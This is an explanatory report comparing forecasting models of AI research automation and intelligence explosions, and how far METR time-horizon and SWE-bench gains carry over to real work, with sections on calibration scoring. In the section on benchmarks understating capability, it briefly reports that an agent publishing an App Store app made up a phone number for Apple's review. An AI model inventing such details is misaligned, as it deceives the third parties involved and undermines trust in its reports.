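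dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

logit(f) = v × ln(C × S / E)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, and C is the amount of compute. f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. The constants α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help research, and β sets how quickly software improvements become harder to find.

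The first equation describes how research improves software. People work only on tasks that AI cannot do, so their effort per remaining task is L / (1 − f). Each remaining task gets twice the human effort when half of the tasks are automated, and 100 times as much when 99% are. Automated tasks never hold up research in this model. The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into the share of tasks automated, f, along an S-curve. A larger v makes this share rise faster as effective compute grows.

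Kwa describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking people.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 25 to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns to research, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns to research, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
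| Growing difficulty of software improvements (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers (L) | Double every year until 2029, then grow by 10% a year |
| Compute (C) | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa draws each input that has a range independently from a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises linearly from the lower end to a most likely value and then falls linearly to the upper end. The median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032 in his headline result and mid-2032 elsewhere in the note. He puts little weight on the exact date. By 2035, most runs have 300 to 3,000 times the research output.

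The second equation is enough for a rough check. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, f starts at 37.5% and 1/v is 2.85. The logit of f must rise from −0.51 to 4.60, so ln(C × S) must rise by 2.85 × 5.11, or about 14.6, which means effective compute must grow about two-million-fold. If software grows by a factor of 5 and compute by a factor of 2.6 each year, the logarithm rises by ln 5 + ln 2.6 = 2.57 a year, so the rise takes 5.7 years and ends in autumn 2031. Kwa's median is about a year later. In his model, compute grows more slowly after 2029 and software improvements become harder to find, although automation speeds up progress.

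In the same check, changing 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 lengthens the wait from 3 years to 8.4, while changing f from 50% to 25% lengthens it only from 5.1 years to 6.3. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, 1/v and β delay the date most. He also found that pushing it past 2036 would require both slow automation and software improvements becoming much harder to find.

Kwa calls three of his assumptions deliberately conservative: growth is never inherently superexponential, AI never automates all of the research, and progress on automated tasks cannot make up for a lack of progress on the rest. The AI Futures Model is less conservative on all three. For example, its share of automated coding tasks follows a curve that levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI can eventually do all of them. Another of Kwa's assumptions makes the date earlier, because it lets more compute keep speeding up research even if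 the amount of labour stays the same.

Leaving out the horizon removes the parameter that Kwa distrusted, but the uncertainty about the distant future moves into v, which has to describe how automation proceeds from today's 25–50% to 99%. One way Kwa suggests to estimate v is to guess how long research tasks take and use the time horizon to work out how many of them AI can do, perhaps correcting for the difference between benchmark tasks and real ones. Tadepalli used a similar method eight months later, without the correction.

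### From task lengths to the human-only share

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to derive the share of AI research that only humans can do. His derivation has four steps.

He ranks research tasks by how long they take a human expert and assumes that an AI system with a time horizon of h can do every task shorter than h and none that are longer. He weights each task by its length, so an eight-hour task counts eight times as much as a one-hour task. The human-only share u is then the share of all working hours spent on tasks longer than h.

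Fourth, he assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length leaves the same fraction of the hours. Above some length h0,

u = u0 × (h / h0)^(−k)

where u0 is the share of hours in tasks longer than h0. The tail index k sets how quickly long tasks become rare. Taking logarithms gives ln u = constant − k × ln h. Since ln h rises by g each year, ln u falls by k × g each year:

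yearly fall in ln u = k × g

Tadepalli's central value for k is 1.31. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% (1 − 2^(−1.31)) of the work that only humans could do before. With g at 1.93, the human-only share falls by a factor of 12.5 in a year.

Tadepalli uses the 96 tasks in METR's suite whose human times come from actual attempts, and estimates k by fitting the tail to the 15 that take more than four hours. Starting the tail at one hour gives a k of 0.52, while a METR study of experienced developers working on their own projects gives 1.87. A doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work if k is 0.52 and 73% if it is 1.87. The longest of the 96 tasks takes 18.5 hours, so the data don't cover tasks that take weeks.

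In Kwa's second equation, when most tasks are already automated, ln(1 − f) falls by v for each unit of growth in ln(C × S), which grows by 2.57 a year at his current rates. In Tadepalli's central case, the log of the human-only share falls by 1.31 × 1.93 = 2.53 a year. The two agree only if 1/v is about 1.0, which is below Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2, so Tadepalli's central case implies that AI takes over research much more quickly than Kwa expects. With k at 0.52 instead of 1.31, 1/v is 2.6, well within the range.

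### Two conditions for an intelligence explosion

Tadepalli asks whether a software intelligence explosion would occur and does not forecast a date. He defines such an explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In his model, it requires progress in two areas.

The capability condition concerns the share of research tasks that only humans can do. If AI gets much faster at the tasks it can do but cannot take over the rest, the people doing the rest become the bottleneck. The efficiency condition concerns how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of compute. If AI becomes able to do more tasks but needs just as much compute to run, the same compute has to cover more tasks, which amounts to a fixed population of AI researchers. A fixed population cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

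Both conditions compare progress with the research effort behind it:

efficiency returns = e / r

capability returns = (k × s × g) / ((1 − m) × r)

Here e is the yearly growth of efficiency and r is the yearly growth of research staff, both in natural logarithms. The software share s is the fraction of the horizon's growth that comes from better software rather than more training compute, and it is needed because compute stays fixed in an explosion. The elasticity m measures how well progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another, with zero meaning not at all.

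Each ratio is the number of times a quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For efficiency, the quantity is the amount of research AI systems can do. For capability, it is the most research that could be done with unlimited AI labour, given the tasks that still need humans. An explosion occurs if both ratios are above 1, because each round of research then produces more than enough progress to sustain the next.

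At the central values, the efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. The capability returns are (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.5 (Tadepalli's unrounded figure is 3.45). The table lists the six inputs, and its last column shows the share of the uncertainty about an explosion that would disappear, on average, if a modeller learned only that input's exact value.

| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution | Sensitivity share |
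|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency (e) | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Log-normal | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff (r) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform | 0.11 |
| Tail index (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform | 0.02 |
| Elasticity between tasks (m) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform | 0.02 |
| Software share (s) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon (g) | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Log-normal | 0.00 |

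Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently 200,000 times. The efficiency returns are above 1 in 56% of draws and the capability returns in 85%. An explosion occurs when both are above 1, which happens in 49% of draws. In 37% of draws only the efficiency returns are too low, in 7% only the capability returns are, and in another 7% both are.

The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. That evidence is noisy and mostly describes past AI development. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80% of draws. That finding does not depend on whether either ratio is above 1.

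The model also omits factors that could change the answer in either direction. One is the need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion. Another is AI with better research taste than the best humans, which is the main driver of explosions in the AI Futures Model.

The sensitivity shares are Sobol indices. An explosion occurs in 49% of draws, so the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Learning the growth of efficiency would remove 45% of this variance on average. The six shares add up to 0.61, and the remaining 0.39 comes from interactions between inputs. For example, slow growth of research staff matters most when efficiency is near the threshold.

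Even 0.45 may understate the importance of efficiency. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year, weighting the first by a half and the others by a sixth each. The lowest estimate covers only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training. It lies far below his sampling range of 0.42 to 2.02, because he averages the uncertainties within the four estimates and leaves out most of the disagreement between them. Using the lowest estimate alone would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1 and rule out an explosion.

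The estimate with the most weight in Tadepalli's result also depends on a public benchmark, though not METR's. It measures how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen for models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

### Why the same trend matters so differently

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Tadepalli's model |
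|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark inputs | METR's 80% horizon and its doubling time, and since August 2026 Epoch's index | None directly | Growth of METR's 50% horizon, METR's task lengths, price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score |
| Value used for METR's trend | Doubling in 5.5 months, later 4 and 4.5 | Not used | Growth rate of 1.93, with a range of 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Output | Date of an automated coder | Date of 99% automation of AI research | Whether an intelligence explosion occurs |
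| Result | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) | Late 2032 (median) | Occurs in 49% of draws |
| Most sensitive to | Difficulty of each further doubling, 2028 to 2049 | Speed of automation and growing difficulty of software improvements | Growth of efficiency (0.45) |

The AI Futures Model uses the horizon as its measure and estimates when the horizon will reach a certain level. That level is up to 18 doublings above the present one, so errors in the length of each doubling add up. Tadepalli's model has no target horizon. It uses only the growth rate, to check whether that rate is high enough.

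At his central values, the capability returns would fall below 1 only if the horizon took about 15 months to double, more than three times as long as it has taken since 2023. Any growth rate from 1.57 to 2.36 keeps the returns above 1 unless other inputs are also unfavourable. When no explosion occurs, the usual reason is slow efficiency growth, which faster horizon growth cannot offset.

The sensitivity share of 0.00 also reflects the narrow range that Tadepalli gave to g, which comes from METR's window since 2023, and means that g does not matter within that range. Treating the published distributions of the two ratios as log-normal reproduces his 49% probability of an explosion, and the same approximation gives estimates for other windows. With METR's long-run trend since 2019 (g = 1.29), the capability returns would be above 1 in about 67% of draws instead of 85%, and an explosion would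 occur in about 39%. With the trend since 2024 (g = 2.86), the figures would be about 95% and 54%. The choice of window can therefore change the probability of an explosion by about 15 percentage points.

The horizon would also matter much more if Tadepalli's model were used to produce a date. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in his 96 METR tasks. If METR's suite were a fair sample of AI research, the human-only share would fall to 1% at a horizon of about 107 hours with k at 1.31. With k at 0.52 and the 74% unchanged, it would fall to 1% at a horizon of about 15,700 hours, or nearly eight working years. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025 with g at 1.93, the horizon would reach 107 hours in mid-2027 and 15,700 hours in early 2030. With METR's long-run g of 1.29, it would reach them in early 2028 and early 2032.

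## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Tadepalli's model assumes that a system with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks can do every research task shorter than eight hours. Most simulations make a similar assumption, because they use progress on a benchmark to measure progress on the work they simulate. The transfer gap is the difference between a system's performance on a benchmark and its performance on the real work the benchmark represents.

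The gap between AI time horizons on benchmarks and on real work can be constant or widen. If it is constant, the horizon on real work is always the same fraction of the benchmark horizon, say a tenth, and follows the benchmark trend after a fixed delay. If it widens, the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon, and the delay gets longer every year. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Cheng wrote that they did not know how large the gap was or whether it was constant or widening. Later studies provide a fair amount of evidence about its size but much less about whether it widens.

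### Tasks that a program can score

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks and several runs per task needs an automatic scorer, so its makers choose tasks with checkable results. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that all of METR's original tasks were of this kind, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR argues in its note on the limits of the time horizon that, because AI companies can train on anything a program can grade, a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, and that this is hard to achieve.

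*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) adds that some leading platforms for running benchmarks are also used for training. Training tasks can then closely resemble test tasks even if no test tasks have leaked.

If companies put more training each year into gradable tasks, and the skills carry over only in part, the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work will widen. This concern applies most to the fast growth since 2024, which is usually attributed to reinforcement learning. A modeller who uses the trend since 2024 should therefore give a widening gap more weight than one who uses the trend since 2019.

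A developer could also deliberately train for the test. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours came from HCAST, a task collection whose paper describes every task. Some of the longer ranges had only a handful of tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests, so training on such contests would raise the measured horizon. The post shows that this was possible but does not show that anyone did it, and METR's enlarged suite makes it harder to do. The best available check, which leaves out METR's public tasks, was inconclusive for Claude Opus 4.6, as described earlier.

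The choice of tasks can also favour AI. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. Work that nobody expects AI to do soon rarely gets into a benchmark, so benchmarks tend to cover the areas where progress is fastest.

Context is a more likely source of a constant gap. On its tracker, METR compares the horizon to what a new hire or remote contractor can do, rather than someone who knows the project. If a job takes a newcomer eight hours and an insider two, the model's horizon is a quarter as long when measured in the insider's time. That gap is two doublings, or almost nine months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. It stays constant only if insiders are faster by the same factor on long projects as on short ones.

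Real work is also less tidy than benchmark tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, notes that AI performance was much lower on less structured, "messy" tasks.

### Leaked and faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and companies soon reported scores on it for nearly every new model. OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. It also reports that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The leaks raise scores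 and the faulty tests lower them, so nobody can correct a published score without knowing which problems the model solved.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of that set, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the set), and a panel of five engineers per task confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation.

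Most of the faults cause correct solutions to fail, either because the tests require details missing from the instructions or because the instructions are misleading. But some tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6%. The score of 80.3% must therefore include at least about 8 points from broken tasks, or about 14 if the engineers' count is right. Weak tests may account for most of these points, but a model could also have guessed the unstated requirement or remembered the original code. OpenAI's figures don't separate these causes.

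*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence of memorisation: given only the description of a fault, models find the right file far more often in the projects SWE-bench uses than in other projects. Memorisation can make a trend too steep, because the answers had been public for longer when newer models were trained. Faulty tests mostly compress the range of scores, by capping them below 100% or keeping them above zero. A modeller can correct for faulty tests by rescoring all the models on the sound tasks alone, but this doesn't remove memorisation.

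### Domains where human time says little

Kwa and Cheng applied METR's method to nine existing benchmarks, using others' published scores. On science questions, mathematics contests and coding, they found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Results in other domains looked very different.

| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and coding | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
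| Using a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar pace, about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubles about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None calculated |

The gap for computer use looks constant. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which take 1.9 to 2.4 years at 131 days each, in line with the two-year lag. The gap for self-driving looks like it is widening, because its doubling time is more than four times as long as METR's for software since 2023. Gaps between domains can therefore be constant or widening. However, neither comparison is between a benchmark and the work it represents, and only the one for computer use is between two benchmarks.

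AI systems can also struggle with short tasks for a long time. Epoch AI gives the example of OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that people complete about 73% of the time, in a median time of 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%, although their time horizon on software tasks was already far longer than that.

Time horizons fail more basically for video understanding, because longer videos are hardly harder for the models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't measure whether the model can do 17 hours of work. Kwa and Cheng suspect that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. The price of a job also failed as a measure of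 difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance coding jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

They therefore treat the time horizon as meaningless if β, the slope of METR's success curve, is below 0.25 for most models. On METR's own tasks, β is about 0.6.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a much weaker link between task length and success on ordinary work than Kwa and colleagues' data show. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, all at least partly text-based and suited to help from a language model. They collected about 12,000 assignments based on these tasks and had 41 models answer them. People with experience in the job rated each answer, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The models succeeded 60% of the time. When an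 assignment took people ten times as long, the logit of the success rate fell by only 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points. The same calculation on Kwa and colleagues' data gives a drop of 1.08 in the logit.

A drop of 0.27 logits for a tenfold increase in task length is 0.08 per doubling, far below Kwa and Cheng's limit. Mertens and colleagues warn that a curve this flat makes the horizon a misleading measure of progress. In their data, the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, but the success rate on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 points a year. On 90-minute tasks, it rose from 60% to 70% between Q2 2024 and Q3 2025, a gain of about 0.36 logits a year. On METR's tasks, a doubling every 131 days with a β of 0.6 gives 1.7 logits a year. The horizon grew faster on office work even though success improved about a fifth as fast, because a small rise in success on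 a nearly flat curve moves the 50% point a long way.

The starting level is distorted even more. On this curve, a model that succeeds on 70% of 90-minute assignments would succeed on half of those that take about 2,000 hours. A simulation that used this horizon would start in 2025 with AI systems able to complete a year-long project half the time. The 2,000-hour figure is an extrapolation, since only 1% of the assignments took longer than about five days.

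Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the flat curve. Errors in the reported times would have to be implausibly large to explain it, with a median factor of 5.5. Computer and mathematical jobs have nearly the same slope as the whole set (−0.29), so subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference from METR's tasks. The format may explain it. Each assignment had to contain all the information it needed, and the models answered in at most 700 words without opening files or dealing with other people, which may remove much of what makes long jobs hard.

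Nguyen and Fithian make the general point that if human time doesn't predict success between two horizons, a large jump from one to the other is a small gain in ability. They find that human time predicts success well on METR's suite as a whole, so the objection doesn't invalidate the software trend. But it does mean that a simulation of office work should track success rates on tasks of a given length instead of the horizon.

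### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified also allows a direct test of transfer, because the maintainers who decide which changes their projects accept can review the models' patches. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Nearly all the patches had passed the automatic tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

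Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have accepted only about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejected patches didn't fix the fault or broke other code, and others worked but didn't meet the project's standards.

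The evidence on growth is much weaker. The success rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when measured by the maintainers' judgement than when measured by the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it has the opposite sign. METR treats the difference as only weak evidence of slower progress.

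Percentage points are also the wrong scale for this question. If real work has a constant tenfold gap and β is 0.6, the gap lowers the logit by 2.0 at every date, but its size in percentage points changes with the success rate.

| Benchmark score | Success on real work | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| 70% | 24% | 46 points |

The difference in percentage points nearly doubles even though the gap in the horizon stays the same, so a slower rise in percentage points doesn't prove that real work progresses more slowly. A better way to check is to fit both trends in logits or in the logarithm of the horizon.

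The average gap is easier to convert. If a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and the maintainers' figure is 36%, the logits differ by about 1.0. With a β of 0.6, that is 1.6 doublings, or a threefold gap, which is about seven months of progress on METR's trend. This estimate is rough because the β comes from METR's suite. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the patch after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the problems.

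### Measuring people at work

During the first developer trial, from February to June 2025, the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified, and most observers expected them to make programmers faster. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

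That result is out of date. In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). The AI Futures Project used these two figures, as uplifts of 1.2 and 1.04, in its August revision.

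Both figures are probably too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, probably in part because pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much this matters. METR's overall speed-up is about 6%, and it rises to 20% under deliberately high assumptions about the missing work.

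METR expects this selection bias to get worse as AI improves, so each new trial will miss more of the gain than the one before. Plotted over time, the trial results would show uplift growing more slowly than benchmark scores even if it were growing just as fast.

The gains from AI shrink between writing code and delivering software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. On a logarithmic scale, releases rose about a quarter as much as activity. A simulation that assumed finished products increase in proportion to coding activity would overstate the gain in output several times over. The study doesn't show whether releases will catch up once other steps, such as reviewing and testing, adapt.

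Research raises the same problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the agents lacked judgement about what counts as a good answer, which automatic scorers seldom test.

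OpenAI's internal research tasks are closer to a time series, but the two readings given earlier disagree. The published success rates imply that the horizon doubles every three to four months, while Naam finds much slower growth in the 80% horizon since June. Both can be right if most of the gains came before June, or if reliability improves more slowly than the chance of an occasional success. The staff's choice of tasks may also have changed, so neither reading shows whether the gap is widening.

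### Signs that benchmarks understate capability

Some benchmark failures have little to do with ability. Kapoor and colleagues give the examples of an agent that meets a CAPTCHA, hits a request limit, or gets stuck on a badly built web page. Large benchmarks also have small budgets per task, because any spending is repeated hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues propose adding a few long, realistic tasks in which people may help the agent past such obstacles and then study the record of what it did.

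In the first experiment, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, including the forms, the privacy policy and the review. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after forgetting where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for the review. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. One success shows that an agent can do the task but not how often it would succeed, so such results belong at the upper end of a distribution.

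Human baselines can be unfair to the models too. A benchmark that expects every patch to be acceptable holds AI to a standard that the maintainers' own projects failed to meet almost a third of the time. METR's horizons use only successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also counted the failed ones, which lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%, equal to only seven to ten weeks of progress on METR's trend. METR left the failures out because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to the models.

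Epoch AI estimated how many hours an engineer would need for the contributions that 41 developers made each day to the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of days worth at least 12 hours rose from 7.1% to 25.1%, and the share worth at least 24 hours rose from 0.7% to 8.2%. The 12-hour share was 14.9% in the repository's first, partial quarter, so part of the rise depends on where the comparison starts. There is also no control group. But these developers are the kind of heavy users that METR's trial probably misses, and their gains look larger than the trial's.

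### Putting the gap into a simulation

The growth equation needs two extra inputs:

ln h_real(T) = ln h0 − ln G + q × g × T

G is the initial gap, so G = 10 means the horizon on real work starts at a tenth of the benchmark horizon. The carry-over rate q is the share of the benchmark's growth that carries over to real work. The gap stays constant if q = 1 and widens if q is below 1.

A constant gap of size G delays every target by the same log2(G) doublings. A tenfold gap adds 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 131 days each. The delay is about 10 months with METR's doubling time since 2024 and 21 months with its doubling time since 2019. A carry-over rate of one half doubles the time to any target. The table again starts from 320 minutes in November 2025 with a g of 1.93.

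| Transfer gap | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| Constant, tenfold (G = 10) | 3.0 years | 4.3 years |
| Half the growth (q = 0.5) | 3.6 years | 6.1 years |
| Both | 6.0 years | 8.5 years |

Halving the growth rate causes a longer delay than a tenfold gap between benchmarks and real work for any target above 53 hours, which is ten times the starting level. For lower targets, the gap causes the longer delay. A forecast of the next year therefore needs a good estimate of the gap, G, while a forecast for the 2030s needs a good estimate of q, the share of benchmark growth that carries over to real work.

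Both G and q belong in the simulation as distributions. Suppose G is log-normal with a 95% range from 1 to 10, which puts the maintainer study's threefold gap near its centre. In the simplest simulation above, with the 2023 window and constant growth, 78% of runs passed a working month by November 2027. Adding this G lowers the share to 18%. If q is also drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1 in half of the runs and stays at 1 in the rest, the share falls to about 11%. A modeller who finds the evidence for understatement convincing can let G go below 1.

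A constant gap of any size leaves Tadepalli's capability returns unchanged, because they depend on g but not on the starting horizon. Halving the growth on real tasks halves the returns, from about 3.5 to 1.7 at his central values. By the approximation used earlier for other windows, the returns would then exceed 1 in about half of the draws instead of 85%.

A modeller should correct for the gap between benchmarks and real work only once. The AI Futures Project's uplift measure is already based on people at work, so it needs no correction. A very long target horizon for an automated coder needs no further correction either, if it was chosen because real projects are messier than METR's tasks. Closing the gap also does not reduce people's work proportionally. METR notes that a model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will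 take longer.

Telling whether the gap is constant or widening requires several years of models, each scored on both benchmarks and real work. If only half of the growth carries over, the horizon on real work falls behind the benchmark horizon by another factor of 2.6 each year, or 6.9 over two years. Single horizon estimates have errors of around a factor of two, so one year of results would hardly show the difference, but two years probably would. METR scored the same patches by tests and by maintainers, which removes much of the error from task choice. Its five models span about 15 months, the newest from September 2025, so repeating the review with 2026 models would be the easiest useful addition.

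To measure a trend in research work that isn't affected by changes in what staff delegate, OpenAI or another company would have to run each new model on the same set of past tasks. To measure productivity, METR is considering trials that give developers set tasks, or that randomly assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Both designs would stop developers from holding back the work they most want to give to AI, but METR expects the second to lose even more of the developers who are enthusiastic about AI.

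## Checking simulated ranges against later results

A modeller can check a simulation's benchmark forecasts within weeks of a new model's release, though it may take years to settle how far benchmark gains carry over to real work. The simplest worked simulation starts in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes and assumes that the horizon doubles every 131 days, with a spread around both numbers. For early February 2026, it gives a median of 7.9 hours and a 95% range of about 4 to 16 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and METR's estimate for it, after the March correction, is 12 hours.

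That is inside the range and above 87% of the runs. But the correction also lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 293 minutes, and a forecast and its outcome should come from the same version of METR's curve. Starting from 293 minutes, the median is 7.2 hours, the range is 3.5 to 15 hours, and 12 hours is above 92% of the runs.

The 12 hours is a noisy reading too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a σ of 0.66. The simulated range describes the model's true horizon, so a range for METR's reading has to include both errors:

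√(0.37² + 0.66²) = 0.76

This gives a range of 1.6 to 32 hours and puts 12 hours at the 75th percentile. The combined σ is somewhat too large because both models were tested on the same tasks, so part of the error cancels.

### Coverage

One later result that falls inside a simulated range is weak evidence that the range was well calibrated. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges, and it should be about 95% for 95% ranges and about 80% for 80% ranges. If n outcomes are independent and each has probability c of falling inside its range, the number inside has a standard deviation of √(n × c × (1 − c)). For ten outcomes and 80% ranges this is 1.3, and even perfectly calibrated ranges will contain six or fewer of the ten outcomes about 12% of the time.

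Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used the same reasoning for yes-or-no predictions in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She listed five tasks, gave AI systems about an 80% chance of managing each by the end of 2026, and expected four of the five predictions to come true. If the tasks are independent and her 80% is correct, there is still about a 6% chance that two or fewer will come true.

Percentiles give more information than a count of how many outcomes fell inside the simulated ranges. For each outcome, the modeller records the percentage of runs that fell below it. Over many outcomes, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster at both ends, the ranges are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the ranges are too wide. A cluster at only one end suggests that the simulations are consistently too high or too low.

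Later results seem to cluster near the top of the worked simulation's range. When the simulation starts from 293 minutes, Opus 4.6 lies at the 92nd percentile. The 16-hour minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, lies at the 90th. GPT-6 Astra lies at the 93rd, based on a figure of roughly 40 hours from METR's new suite that Faisal reports at third hand.

But the three results are far from independent, because their percentiles all depend on the same starting level. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was 8.2 hours instead of 4.9, the medians for the three later models become 12, 17 and 36 hours, close to the results. A single underestimate in November 2025 could therefore explain all three results, and so could faster growth. A modeller who wants independent checks needs forecasts from different starting dates, and preferably on different benchmarks.

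### Scores for width and accuracy

Coverage alone favors wide ranges. A range from one minute to a million hours will contain every outcome but is too wide to be useful. Three common scores also account for width, and lower is better for all three. Here y is the outcome, and all values are natural logarithms of hours.

The interval score uses only the two ends of the range, l and u:

interval score = (u − l) + (2 / a) × miss

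Here a is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range (0.05 for a 95% range). The miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the outcome is inside. For a 95% range, each unit of miss therefore counts 40 times as much as a unit of width.

The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a bell curve with centre μ it is

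log loss = ln σ + 0.92 + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) suits Monte Carlo simulations, because a modeller can calculate it from the runs without a formula for the distribution:

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

X and X′ are two runs picked at random. The first term measures how far the runs are from the outcome, and the second reduces the penalty for spread among the runs. If all the runs are identical, the CRPS is the absolute error, so it can also be used to compare a range with a single-number forecast.

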